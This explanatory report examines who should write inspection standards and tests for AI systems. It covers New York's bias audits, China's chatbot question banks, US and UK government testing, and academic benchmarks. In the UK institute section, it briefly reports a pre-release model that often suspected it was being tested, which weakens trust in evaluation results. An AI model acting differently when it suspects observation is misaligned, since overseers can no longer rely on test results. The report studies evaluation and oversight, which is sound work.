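# Who Should Write the Tests for AI Systems: Independent Inspection Standards and Regulator-Defined Tests

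## What an inspection standard contains and who can write one

An inspection standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a written set of criteria, procedures and reporting rules that an outsider uses to examine an AI system or the company that built it. Universities, civil-society groups, professional bodies and governments all write such standards. When a public authority sets the measure, the method or the pass mark, the result is a regulator-defined test. Outside inspection is routine in much of the economy, from company accounts to food supply chains. AI systems get less rigorous scrutiny, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for inspecting the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

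People inspected algorithms from outside long before chatbots existed. In the 1980s, American Airlines shared its flight-booking program with other airlines. An audit found that the program put American's own flights at the top of any search, even when they were longer or more expensive, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 813* (2026), a bill on AI standards. An auditor can easily check a ranked list of flights against a timetable and a price list. A chatbot can talk about anything, so someone first has to decide what to look for, and writing that decision down is most of the work of making a standard.

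### The six parts, with one chatbot

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards organisations maintain for all kinds of testing and certification, defines a "scheme" as a set of rules that describes the objects of assessment, identifies the requirements and supplies the methodology. This is close to an inspection standard. For AI, it is useful to divide the methodology further, because most of the disputes are about its components. An inspection standard then has six parts: the object of the inspection, the criteria, the procedure, the evidence the inspector may see, the rule for reaching a verdict, and the report.

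A hypothetical phone company runs a customer-service chatbot in its app. Many of its users are teenagers asking about bills and lost phones. Occasionally, one of them says in the middle of a complaint about a phone that they want to hurt themselves. The company licenses the chatbot's underlying language model from an AI developer and adds its own instructions and filters.

An inspector could examine the bare language model, the chatbot as it runs in the app, or the company's whole way of dealing with young customers, and could reach a different verdict on each. The bare model may give bad answers that the app's filter would catch, and the app may do well even though nobody at the company reads the alerts it sends. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from one part examined in isolation an "abstraction error". If the standard covers the chatbot as it runs in the app, including the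 hand-off to human staff, the underlying model falls outside the inspection. This is a real gap because Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if that model has had its own audit.

The criteria state what counts as good enough, and their author can write them as performance standards or design standards. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrates the difference with a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and leaves the maker free to choose the material, while a design standard requires copper of a given gauge. For the chatbot, a design criterion might require a particular keyword filter. A performance criterion would require the chatbot to give the number of a crisis line and offer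 a human whenever a user discloses an intention of self-harm. California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, puts a similar duty on companion chatbots. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards because they leave room for invention. They also warn that a buyer learns little about a coffee pot's electrical safety from a standard that covers the cord but omits the heating element. Similarly, criteria that dealt only with self-harm would not cover a chatbot that talks a fifteen-year-old into an expensive contract.

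Whoever writes a standard has to judge how narrow to make the criteria. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, arranges inspections on a scale from exploratory, where the inspector looks for any harm, to specific, where the inspector applies one defined metric. Specific findings are better at forcing a company to act, but exploration is more likely to uncover harms that nobody had listed. A standard for the phone company should probably reserve some of the inspector's time, perhaps a day, for exploration, because teenagers use software in ways its makers did not plan.

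The standard then sets out the procedure, including who writes the trial conversations, how many there are, and how often the inspector repeats them. Repetition matters more here than with water pipes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that small changes in a prompt's wording or in technical settings can shift a model's results, and that the same prompt can draw different answers on different runs. The procedure also has to measure the right thing, which here is whether the chatbot recognises distress in a fourteen-year-old's slang, twenty messages into an argument about a cracked screen. Asking it for the number of a crisis line shows only that it has the number. In this example, the standard therefore calls for 300 different conversations of the harder sort, with a sample of them repeated.

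The inspector's level of access is often the most contested part of a standard. With black-box access, the inspector can only type messages and read replies. Gray-box access adds some of the inner workings, such as the model's intermediate reasoning or samples of internal logs. White-box access covers everything, including the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. The phone company cannot grant white-box access because the developer holds the weights. Black-box access is enough to run the 300 conversations, but the inspector needs the chatbot's logs and the complaints file to learn how real teenagers fared, and interviews with staff to learn whether anyone acted on the complaints. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that an auditor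 with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and he gives talking to people priority over reading documents.

The inspector also needs a rule for turning evidence into a verdict. Bogen advises defining the acceptable range before running the test, so that no one can see the score and then decide it is good enough. The verdict need not be pass or fail. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), a framework written at a university, includes a "maturity matrix", a rubric for grading both the process behind a system and the quality of the outcome.

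Whatever form the rule takes, the number of trial conversations limits what a pass can show. Suppose the standard requires no failures in the 300 conversations, and the chatbot achieves that. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of a clean run would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 1%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with one failure in a hundred. If 20,000 teenagers a year raise the subject with the chatbot, that could mean 200 bad answers. Even this figure assumes that the trial conversations resemble the real ones.

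The last element of an inspection standard is the report. Illinois's SB 315, a bill on frontier developers that the state legislature passed in 2026, offers a fair example of what a report contains. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor must describe whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess internal controls, name the personnel, disclose conflicts of interest, set out the method and the information reviewed, and sign. State officials may see the whole report, while the public gets a high-level summary from the developer. Brundage and colleagues would also have the report state the conditions under which its conclusion stays valid, because AI systems change so often that a finding can mislead within days or weeks. For the phone company, the obvious condition is that it keeps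 using the same model.

### Tests, audits and certificates

Writers on AI policy often use the terms in this area interchangeably, as Bogen complains. The differences matter when a company announces that an outsider has "checked" its product.

| Term | Meaning | In the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A measurement of what an AI model can do or tends to do | A researcher measures how often the model recognises distress in slang |
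| Test | A determination of one or more characteristics by a set procedure | A laboratory runs the 300 conversations and records the replies |
| Audit | An examination of evidence to judge how far something meets requirements stated beforehand | An inspector weighs the test results, complaints and interviews, and reports a conclusion |
| Certification | A formal statement by an inspector that a system or organisation meets a standard | The inspector issues a certificate for the current version |
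| Accreditation | A formal finding by a higher body that an inspector is competent and impartial | A national body examines the inspector |

Carnahan and Phelps stress that testing does not include a statement that the product conforms. Someone has to review the test result, decide whether the product conforms, and put their name to the decision. According to ISO/IEC, a certificate is not a legal guarantee either. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a particular claim is true. If the phone company claims that a human joins every self-harm conversation within a minute, the inspector can verify that from the logs without evaluating the model.

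Assessments are also classified by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the provider examines its own product. In a second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer, examines it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant who acts for a company and under its control is still carrying out a first-party assessment, so some of what AI developers describe as third-party work is first-party. The Frontier Model Forum lists "supplementation" as one function of outside assessors, in which they provide expertise or extra staff for the developer's internal testing. Whether such work counts as third-party depends on who controls it.

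The ISO/IEC vocabulary lists regulators that protect consumers among the organisations representing users, which makes a regulator's own inspection second-party. AI policy mostly does not follow this classification. In AI policy, a third-party audit is an examination by someone who is neither the developer nor its customer, ending in a reported conclusion, and a government body can carry one out.

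### Who writes the test and who runs it

A government can do both jobs. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

A government can also write the test and have private inspectors run it, as New York City does with AI hiring tools under a 2021 law. For the phone company, a state agency would publish the 300 conversations and the pass mark, and the company would hire a firm to run the test.

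In another arrangement, the state sets only the outcome it wants (for example, that chatbots must not make self-harm by minors more likely), and approved private bodies write tests for it. The version of California's SB 813 before the Assembly in July 2026 leaned this way because outside experts could submit their own standards, although a state commission would also have published standards.

Private bodies can also design and run tests without the state. METR, a non-profit, designs its own evaluations of what advanced models can do and runs them with developers' cooperation.

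The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists other proposals, including a single semi-independent tester and outside assessors who work inside AI companies. Placing assessors inside a company changes the evidence they see but does not determine who writes the criteria they apply, so it could be combined with any of the arrangements above.

### Why authorship is in dispute

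Who writes the test matters more because outsiders who distrust it cannot easily run their own. Developers hold the logs, the internal results and usually the model itself. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers do let an outsider in, it is typically under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. According to the UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), firms withhold information from inspectors on grounds of commercial confidentiality, and some fear that sharing too much would endanger the security of their systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims for AI still rest "entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. This describes the usual case, but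 "entirely" overstates it, since the British and American governments also do some testing. These limits on access support a strong role for the state, which can compel a company to open its files.

Staffing is an argument for the private sector. Brundage and colleagues expect private auditors to pay better than government agencies and to grow faster, though several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and so have a stake in the question. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 813 unless amended, objected that no group of seven commissioners could know enough to judge standards for healthcare, finance, transport and all other fields. In response, the Assembly committee suggested more staff or expert working groups.

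Private inspectors are also short of staff. The UK roadmap counts 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in 2024, relatively few of them third-party firms, and providers report trouble finding people who know machine learning as well as law and standards. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Moving inspection out of government does not increase the number of people with these skills, though private firms may find it easier to pay them.

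There are still few agreed measures for anyone to apply. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that academics, industry, government and civil society have all produced guidelines, but that it is still notoriously hard to build an evaluation that reliably measures what its makers intend. There is little agreement even on which risks matter most. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum concedes that without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently, which makes results hard to compare. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls the existing work fragmented and largely ad hoc.

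This is a problem for every candidate author. A regulator that sets a pass mark today may base it on a measure that tracks the wrong thing. The UK Government gives a similar reason for holding back from certifying inspectors' methods, saying that a certificate could imply a consensus that does not exist. But if the regulator waits, each inspector uses a different measure, and a parent who sees certificates on two chatbots cannot tell whether they mean the same thing.

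## Tests written by the regulator

A regulator can settle disputes over which measure to use by requiring everyone to use the same one. New York City chose a formula for testing hiring software but set no pass mark. China set pass marks for chatbots but let companies write the questions. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for government access to the most advanced AI models before release, but the administration has not made the details of the testing public.

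### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores or screens candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates ten business days before using it. The law was the first to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing them in July 2023, after two delays.

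The rules specify the auditor's calculations. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 30 of the men and 20 of the women for an interview, giving selection rates of 30% and 20%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the ratio is 1 for men and 20% / 30%, or about 0.67, for women. The auditor repeats the calculation for each category of race and ethnicity, and for combinations of race and sex. If the tool gives scores instead of choosing people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

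Under the "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8, such as 0.67, as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, although the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission describes this as only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 has no such threshold. The regulator's guidance, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no particular action after a bad result. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.2, may keep using it as long as the employer publishes the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city was relying on publicity to lead applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, and employers to look for fairer tools.

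The formula also ignores the size of the groups. If a tool selects three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is again 0.67, but one more successful woman would have closed the gap. DCWP does not require statistical significance, and it lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The median is also a crude measure for tools that score candidates. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of scorers, two groups can score above the median at the same rate but reach the top tenth at very different rates.

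### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because they knew of no public register kept by the city, and employers posted the documents in many different places. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios appeared when auditors compared applicants by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

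The researchers could count low ratios across 11 auditors only because the city had required every auditor to use the same measure. If each auditor had chosen its own definition of bias, the researchers could not have counted the results together.

The 53% looks far worse than the earlier count by Wright and colleagues, who found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386. Much of the difference may come from the unit of counting. Those 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 each. At that rate, if low ratios occur independently, a report with 30 ratios has roughly an even chance of containing at least one. The same set of audits could therefore be accurately described as having low results in about 2% of ratios or in about half of reports.

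Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The law excludes these applicants from the calculation, though the auditor must state how many there are. DCWP forbids auditors to infer the missing race or sex.

The researchers tested how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* applicants of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*). For instance, the example above might also include 25 applicants who did not give their sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 20/125,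 or 16%, and its ratio to the men's rate would fall to 0.53. If the tool selected all 25, the women's rate would be 45/125, or 36%, and the ratio would be 1.2, so the tool could have favoured women even though the published ratio was 0.67.

On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios could lie below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. This figure is more plausible but still high for documents that some companies presented as proof of fairness.

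Some audits did not measure the hiring tool. When an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use "test data". DCWP has deliberately set no requirements for this data, to leave room for good practice to develop. About 16% of the reports used it. In one, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, so job seekers could learn nothing about the tool from the report. In another, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

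An auditor may pool real data from many employers that use the same tool, and an employer may rely on the pooled result if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. But employers set different cut-off scores, so one company's use of a tool may be fair while another's is not. A reader of a pooled audit usually cannot tell how much of the data came from the company that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found "silent duplicates", their term for audits posted by different employers that contain many identical figures without explanation.

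Auditors even interpreted the formula differently. The city's one-sentence definition divides a group's rate by the highest rate, so the result cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. The definition needed more drafting because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the point of comparison.

The law sets no pass mark, so companies set their own. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards, including tools for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed anyone. Early news coverage made a similar mistake by describing the law as a requirement to prove that hiring software was free of bias, when the law requires companies to publish a number.

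### Who published, and who checked

Few employers published audits. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues sent 155 Cornell University students to look for the documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses well. It is also three years old, though Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

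The study cannot establish how many of the 95% of employers with missing audits were breaking the law. An employer owes an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached another way. Two companies can use identical software and only one of them will owe an audit, depending on how much weight its hiring managers give the score, which outsiders cannot see. A missing audit may mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not cover it, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

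An employer with a bad audit also had a reason to hide it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, although Wright and colleagues could not establish why. The published audits probably showed better results than the unpublished ones.

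Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers avoided the problem by giving up the software, even though the city had not yet brought an enforcement action. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because nobody audits the human recruiters who take over.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the regulator, DCWP, covering July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results, according to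 Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's general hotline, with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. DCWP had received very few complaints about hiring tools, but given these results, the low number is not good evidence that employers were following the law.

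The 17 potential violations can't be used to estimate the share of the city's employers that fall short. One company could account for several violations, and all 32 companies were on the list because researchers had already found their audits online, so the Comptroller was checking employers that had at least tried to comply. The result reflects very badly on the regulator's ability to read an audit, but it doesn't show how many employers had not tried to comply.

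DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, including better routing of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt, who report this reply, write for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department has this power and rarely uses it.

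A better formula would have done little to fix these problems, because the employer decides whether the law applies and the regulator relies on complaints from applicants who cannot know what the software did with their application.

Enforcement may become tougher. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and staff, and a new division for research and data analysis. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

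Connecticut's SB5, which takes effect for hiring tools in October 2027, borrows from the New York framework but leaves out the compulsory audit, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Employers must tell applicants that they use a tool, what it is for and what data it analyses. Courts hearing discrimination claims may consider an employer's anti-bias testing, which gives employers some reason to test, but the public gets no test results to compare.

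### China's question banks

China requires companies to carry out a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The national standard for these services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. The figures here come from the 2024 document.

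The document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state or the promotion of violence or obscenity. The other four cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for specialised uses such as medical information. The company must build three banks of questions and test its model on a sample from each.

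| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third bank stops a company from passing by having its chatbot refuse every question that touches on politics. It has to include questions about China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, and the chatbot must answer nearly all of them. A standard for the phone company's chatbot in the earlier example could include a similar bank, to keep the chatbot from sending every unhappy teenager to a crisis line.

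The samples are large enough that a chatbot giving acceptable answers 88% of the time would reach the 90% pass mark on 1,000 questions in only about 3% of attempts. But the pass mark is lenient, since it allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. It also applies to the sample as a whole, not to each risk separately. With 31 risks and 1,000 questions, each risk gets about 32 questions on average, so a chatbot could fail every question on one risk and still pass.

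Chinese companies face a stricter duty than New York's employers. They must test before launch, reach a set score, and file the results with the cyberspace authorities, who can delay the service. The required scores are fixed percentages, but the results are not fully comparable because each company assembles its own question bank within the prescribed categories, whether it runs the assessment itself or hires someone to do it. A company that scores 95% may simply have written easier questions than one that scores 92%.

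The Financial Times reported in July 2024, in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, that Chinese officials were testing models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba with batches of their own questions. The authorities do not publish a common question set with each model's score, so the public cannot compare two chatbots that have both passed.

The test deals almost entirely with what a chatbot says. The 2024 document mentions longer-term dangers, such as AI systems that deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make a biological weapon, but it sets no question bank or pass mark for them. The test reflects the priorities of the government that wrote it. The same authority decides which political statements count as a security risk and whether a service may launch, so the test serves censorship as well as safety. Any regulator-defined test gives the regulator some of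 this power, and in China no independent court or legislature is likely to restrain it.

### Testing before release in the United States

The US government has set no public pass mark for advanced AI models. The executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

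It is reasonable to describe this power as licensing. The government took two leading products off the market for 19 days, which no private inspector could have done and New York's regulator has never come close to doing. But a licensing system normally has published conditions. A developer planning its next model needs to know which results would lead to a withdrawal, and the public needs to know which risk the government thought it was preventing. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was still withholding this information in early November.

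Some of the secrecy is defensible. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen may contain dangerous material, and developers could train their models on any questions the government published. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the categories of risk, the level of capability that would cause concern, and the outcome for each model. Without these, nobody outside the government can check whether it holds competing companies to the same standard.

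The government's specialist testers work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An Associated Press investigation of 8 November 2026, published as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre was struggling. Its budget is $10 million a year. In April its director lost the job within days of starting, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one AI company shares the critics' concern about weak government testing.

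The same investigation cited two anonymous former government officials who said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This is weak evidence on its own, but an earlier report is consistent with it. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. The story, which cited a White House official, said they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. It also said the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

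Critics of the arrangement fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Its defenders reply that being close to the president may bring a tiny agency prominence and money. Both could be right. The decision to stop publishing makes the critics' fear harder to dismiss, because readers can't tell whether someone has softened reports they never see. Politics could also hurt a company, since an administration that can withdraw a model without stating its criteria could use that power against a developer it dislikes.

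ABC News contrasts CAISSI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. A car buyer can look up how a model performed, and a manufacturer that suspects unfair treatment can point to its competitors' results. Both agencies belong to the executive branch, but outsiders can use NHTSA's published tests to hold it accountable, while CAISSI currently offers them much less to use.

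### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work with less power but a larger budget. ABC News puts its annual budget at about eight times CAISSI's, which would be around $80 million. The British government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the department responsible for science and technology. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for a developer's decision to release a model, and will not declare any system "safe". Developers give it access voluntarily, and it cannot stop them from releasing a model that does badly.

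This arrangement has advantages. A developer that shows the institute an unfinished model does not risk losing permission to sell it, so it has less reason to hide a weakness. The institute can change its tests as models change, without first amending a regulation. It also publishes findings that are awkward for both the developer and itself. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes results from a pre-release version of an Anthropic model that frequently considered that it might be undergoing a test, which makes the institute's own measurements harder to trust.

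However, the institute imposes no general duty on companies, which can refuse access, offer it too late for a thorough examination, or cooperate on one model and not the next. The institute also belongs to a government department, so ministers could put pressure on it, much as critics fear the White House will on CAISSI. When its tests find a safety problem, only the developer can decide to fix it. If the developer would rather release the model on schedule, British testers have no equivalent of the order that took Anthropic's models off the market in June.

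## Standards written by universities

University researchers can study a question that no regulator has asked and publish the answer whether or not the company they study likes it, though a university cannot delay a product, demand a company's files or fine anyone. To write an inspection standard, a research group defines the property it cares about, builds a measure, checks that the measure tracks the property, publishes its data and code, and revises the standard as critics find faults. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has done this for AI models and for the companies that make them. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other products build on.

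### HELM

In 2022, developers of language models mostly published results on tests they chose themselves, and some prominent models had no test in common. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions.

The HELM researchers began by listing the situations in which people might use a language model and the qualities people might want from it. They then chose what they had the resources to test. Each of HELM's 16 core "scenarios" is a task in a given subject area and language, such as answering questions about news in English. The researchers applied up to seven groups of metrics to each scenario: accuracy, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity, efficiency and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. They measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs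 of scenario and metric group. Because they had started from a full list, they could also publish what they had left out, including core scenarios in any language other than English.

Before HELM, the average model had published results for 17.9% of the core scenarios, and HELM raised this to 96.0%. Every model received the same simple prompts, because the details of prompting could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some models would have done better with prompts written for them. The scores therefore compare models under one set of conditions and do not show the best each can do.

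Measuring the same task in several ways changed some conclusions. On questions about stories, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia scored 72.6%, the third-best result. When the researchers added disturbances such as typos, its score fell to 38.9%. A company that looked only at accuracy might have bought a chatbot that handled customers' typos poorly.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) praises HELM for publishing every model's answer to every question, but criticises its narrow data. HELM tested sentiment analysis, the ability to judge whether a text is positive or negative, only on English film reviews. A model that recognises a negative film review may still fail to recognise that a customer's complaint is negative.

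The Stanford team revised HELM often. A year after the first release, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a smaller benchmark for general capabilities. Versions for medicine, images and audio followed.

### Whether the tests measure the right thing

A test has "construct validity" if its score is good evidence about the property in its name. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks from the social sciences. The first, convergent validity, is that several tests of the same property, such as mathematical reasoning, should give similar rankings. The second, discriminant validity, is that those tests should agree with each other more than they agree with tests of something else. For the phone company's chatbot, scores on a test of recognising distress should correlate with the judgements of experienced counsellors.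 If they correlate just as closely with the chatbot's general reading ability, the test is probably measuring reading.

Many published tests do badly by this standard. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review led from Oxford, started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. A team of 29 experts then checked these by hand, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

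They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", which researchers understand in different ways. About 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a stated and widely accepted definition. Just over half the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

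Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose a buyer is choosing between two models, one that answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and another that answers 78%. If the two sets of answers are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.6 percentage points, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. Researchers can often narrow the margin by comparing the models question by question.

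Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including a precise definition of what is being tested, separate scores for separate sub-skills, and a representative sample of questions. One of their examples is a school mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

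The review has its own measurement problems. Most papers had one primary reviewer, and when two people reviewed a sample of 46, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review's percentages are therefore imprecise, especially for questions of judgement such as whether a definition is contested. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, and their authors include company researchers as well as academics. Even so, all 445 had passed peer review at a leading conference, so a regulator should not treat peer review as proof that a test is ready for an inspection.

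### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index scores companies on what they tell the public. Transparency is a vague idea, so the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), broke it into 100 "concrete, specific, and decidable" indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its model. Each is worth one point. The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies.

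| Area | Indicators | Example of what a company must disclose | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model | 34 | Energy used in the final training run | 9.2 |
| The model and its release | 30 | Outside bodies that tested it before release | 13.8 |
| Use and effects after release | 36 | Policy on legal action against good-faith outside testers | 17.8 |

Seven companies filled in their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two team members then scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Random yes-or-no answers would match half the time, and correcting for this gives an agreement score of about 0.79, compared with 0.52 on the same scale for the Oxford-led reviewers. The two projects asked different questions, so the comparison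 is rough, but it suggests that narrow factual indicators are easier to apply consistently.

The researchers sent each company its draft scores and gave it a week to respond. On average, companies clarified or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average. An inspector who skipped this step would have missed a lot of information, although companies with time to argue their case probably gained the most from it.

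IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues describe this as a decline in transparency, but they had also changed the test. Nine indicators stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones, and 55 were new. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The group of companies changed too. Some developers did withdraw information they had once published, such as AI21 Labs' figures for energy use, but the 17-point fall doesn't separate changes in the companies from the effect of the stricter test.

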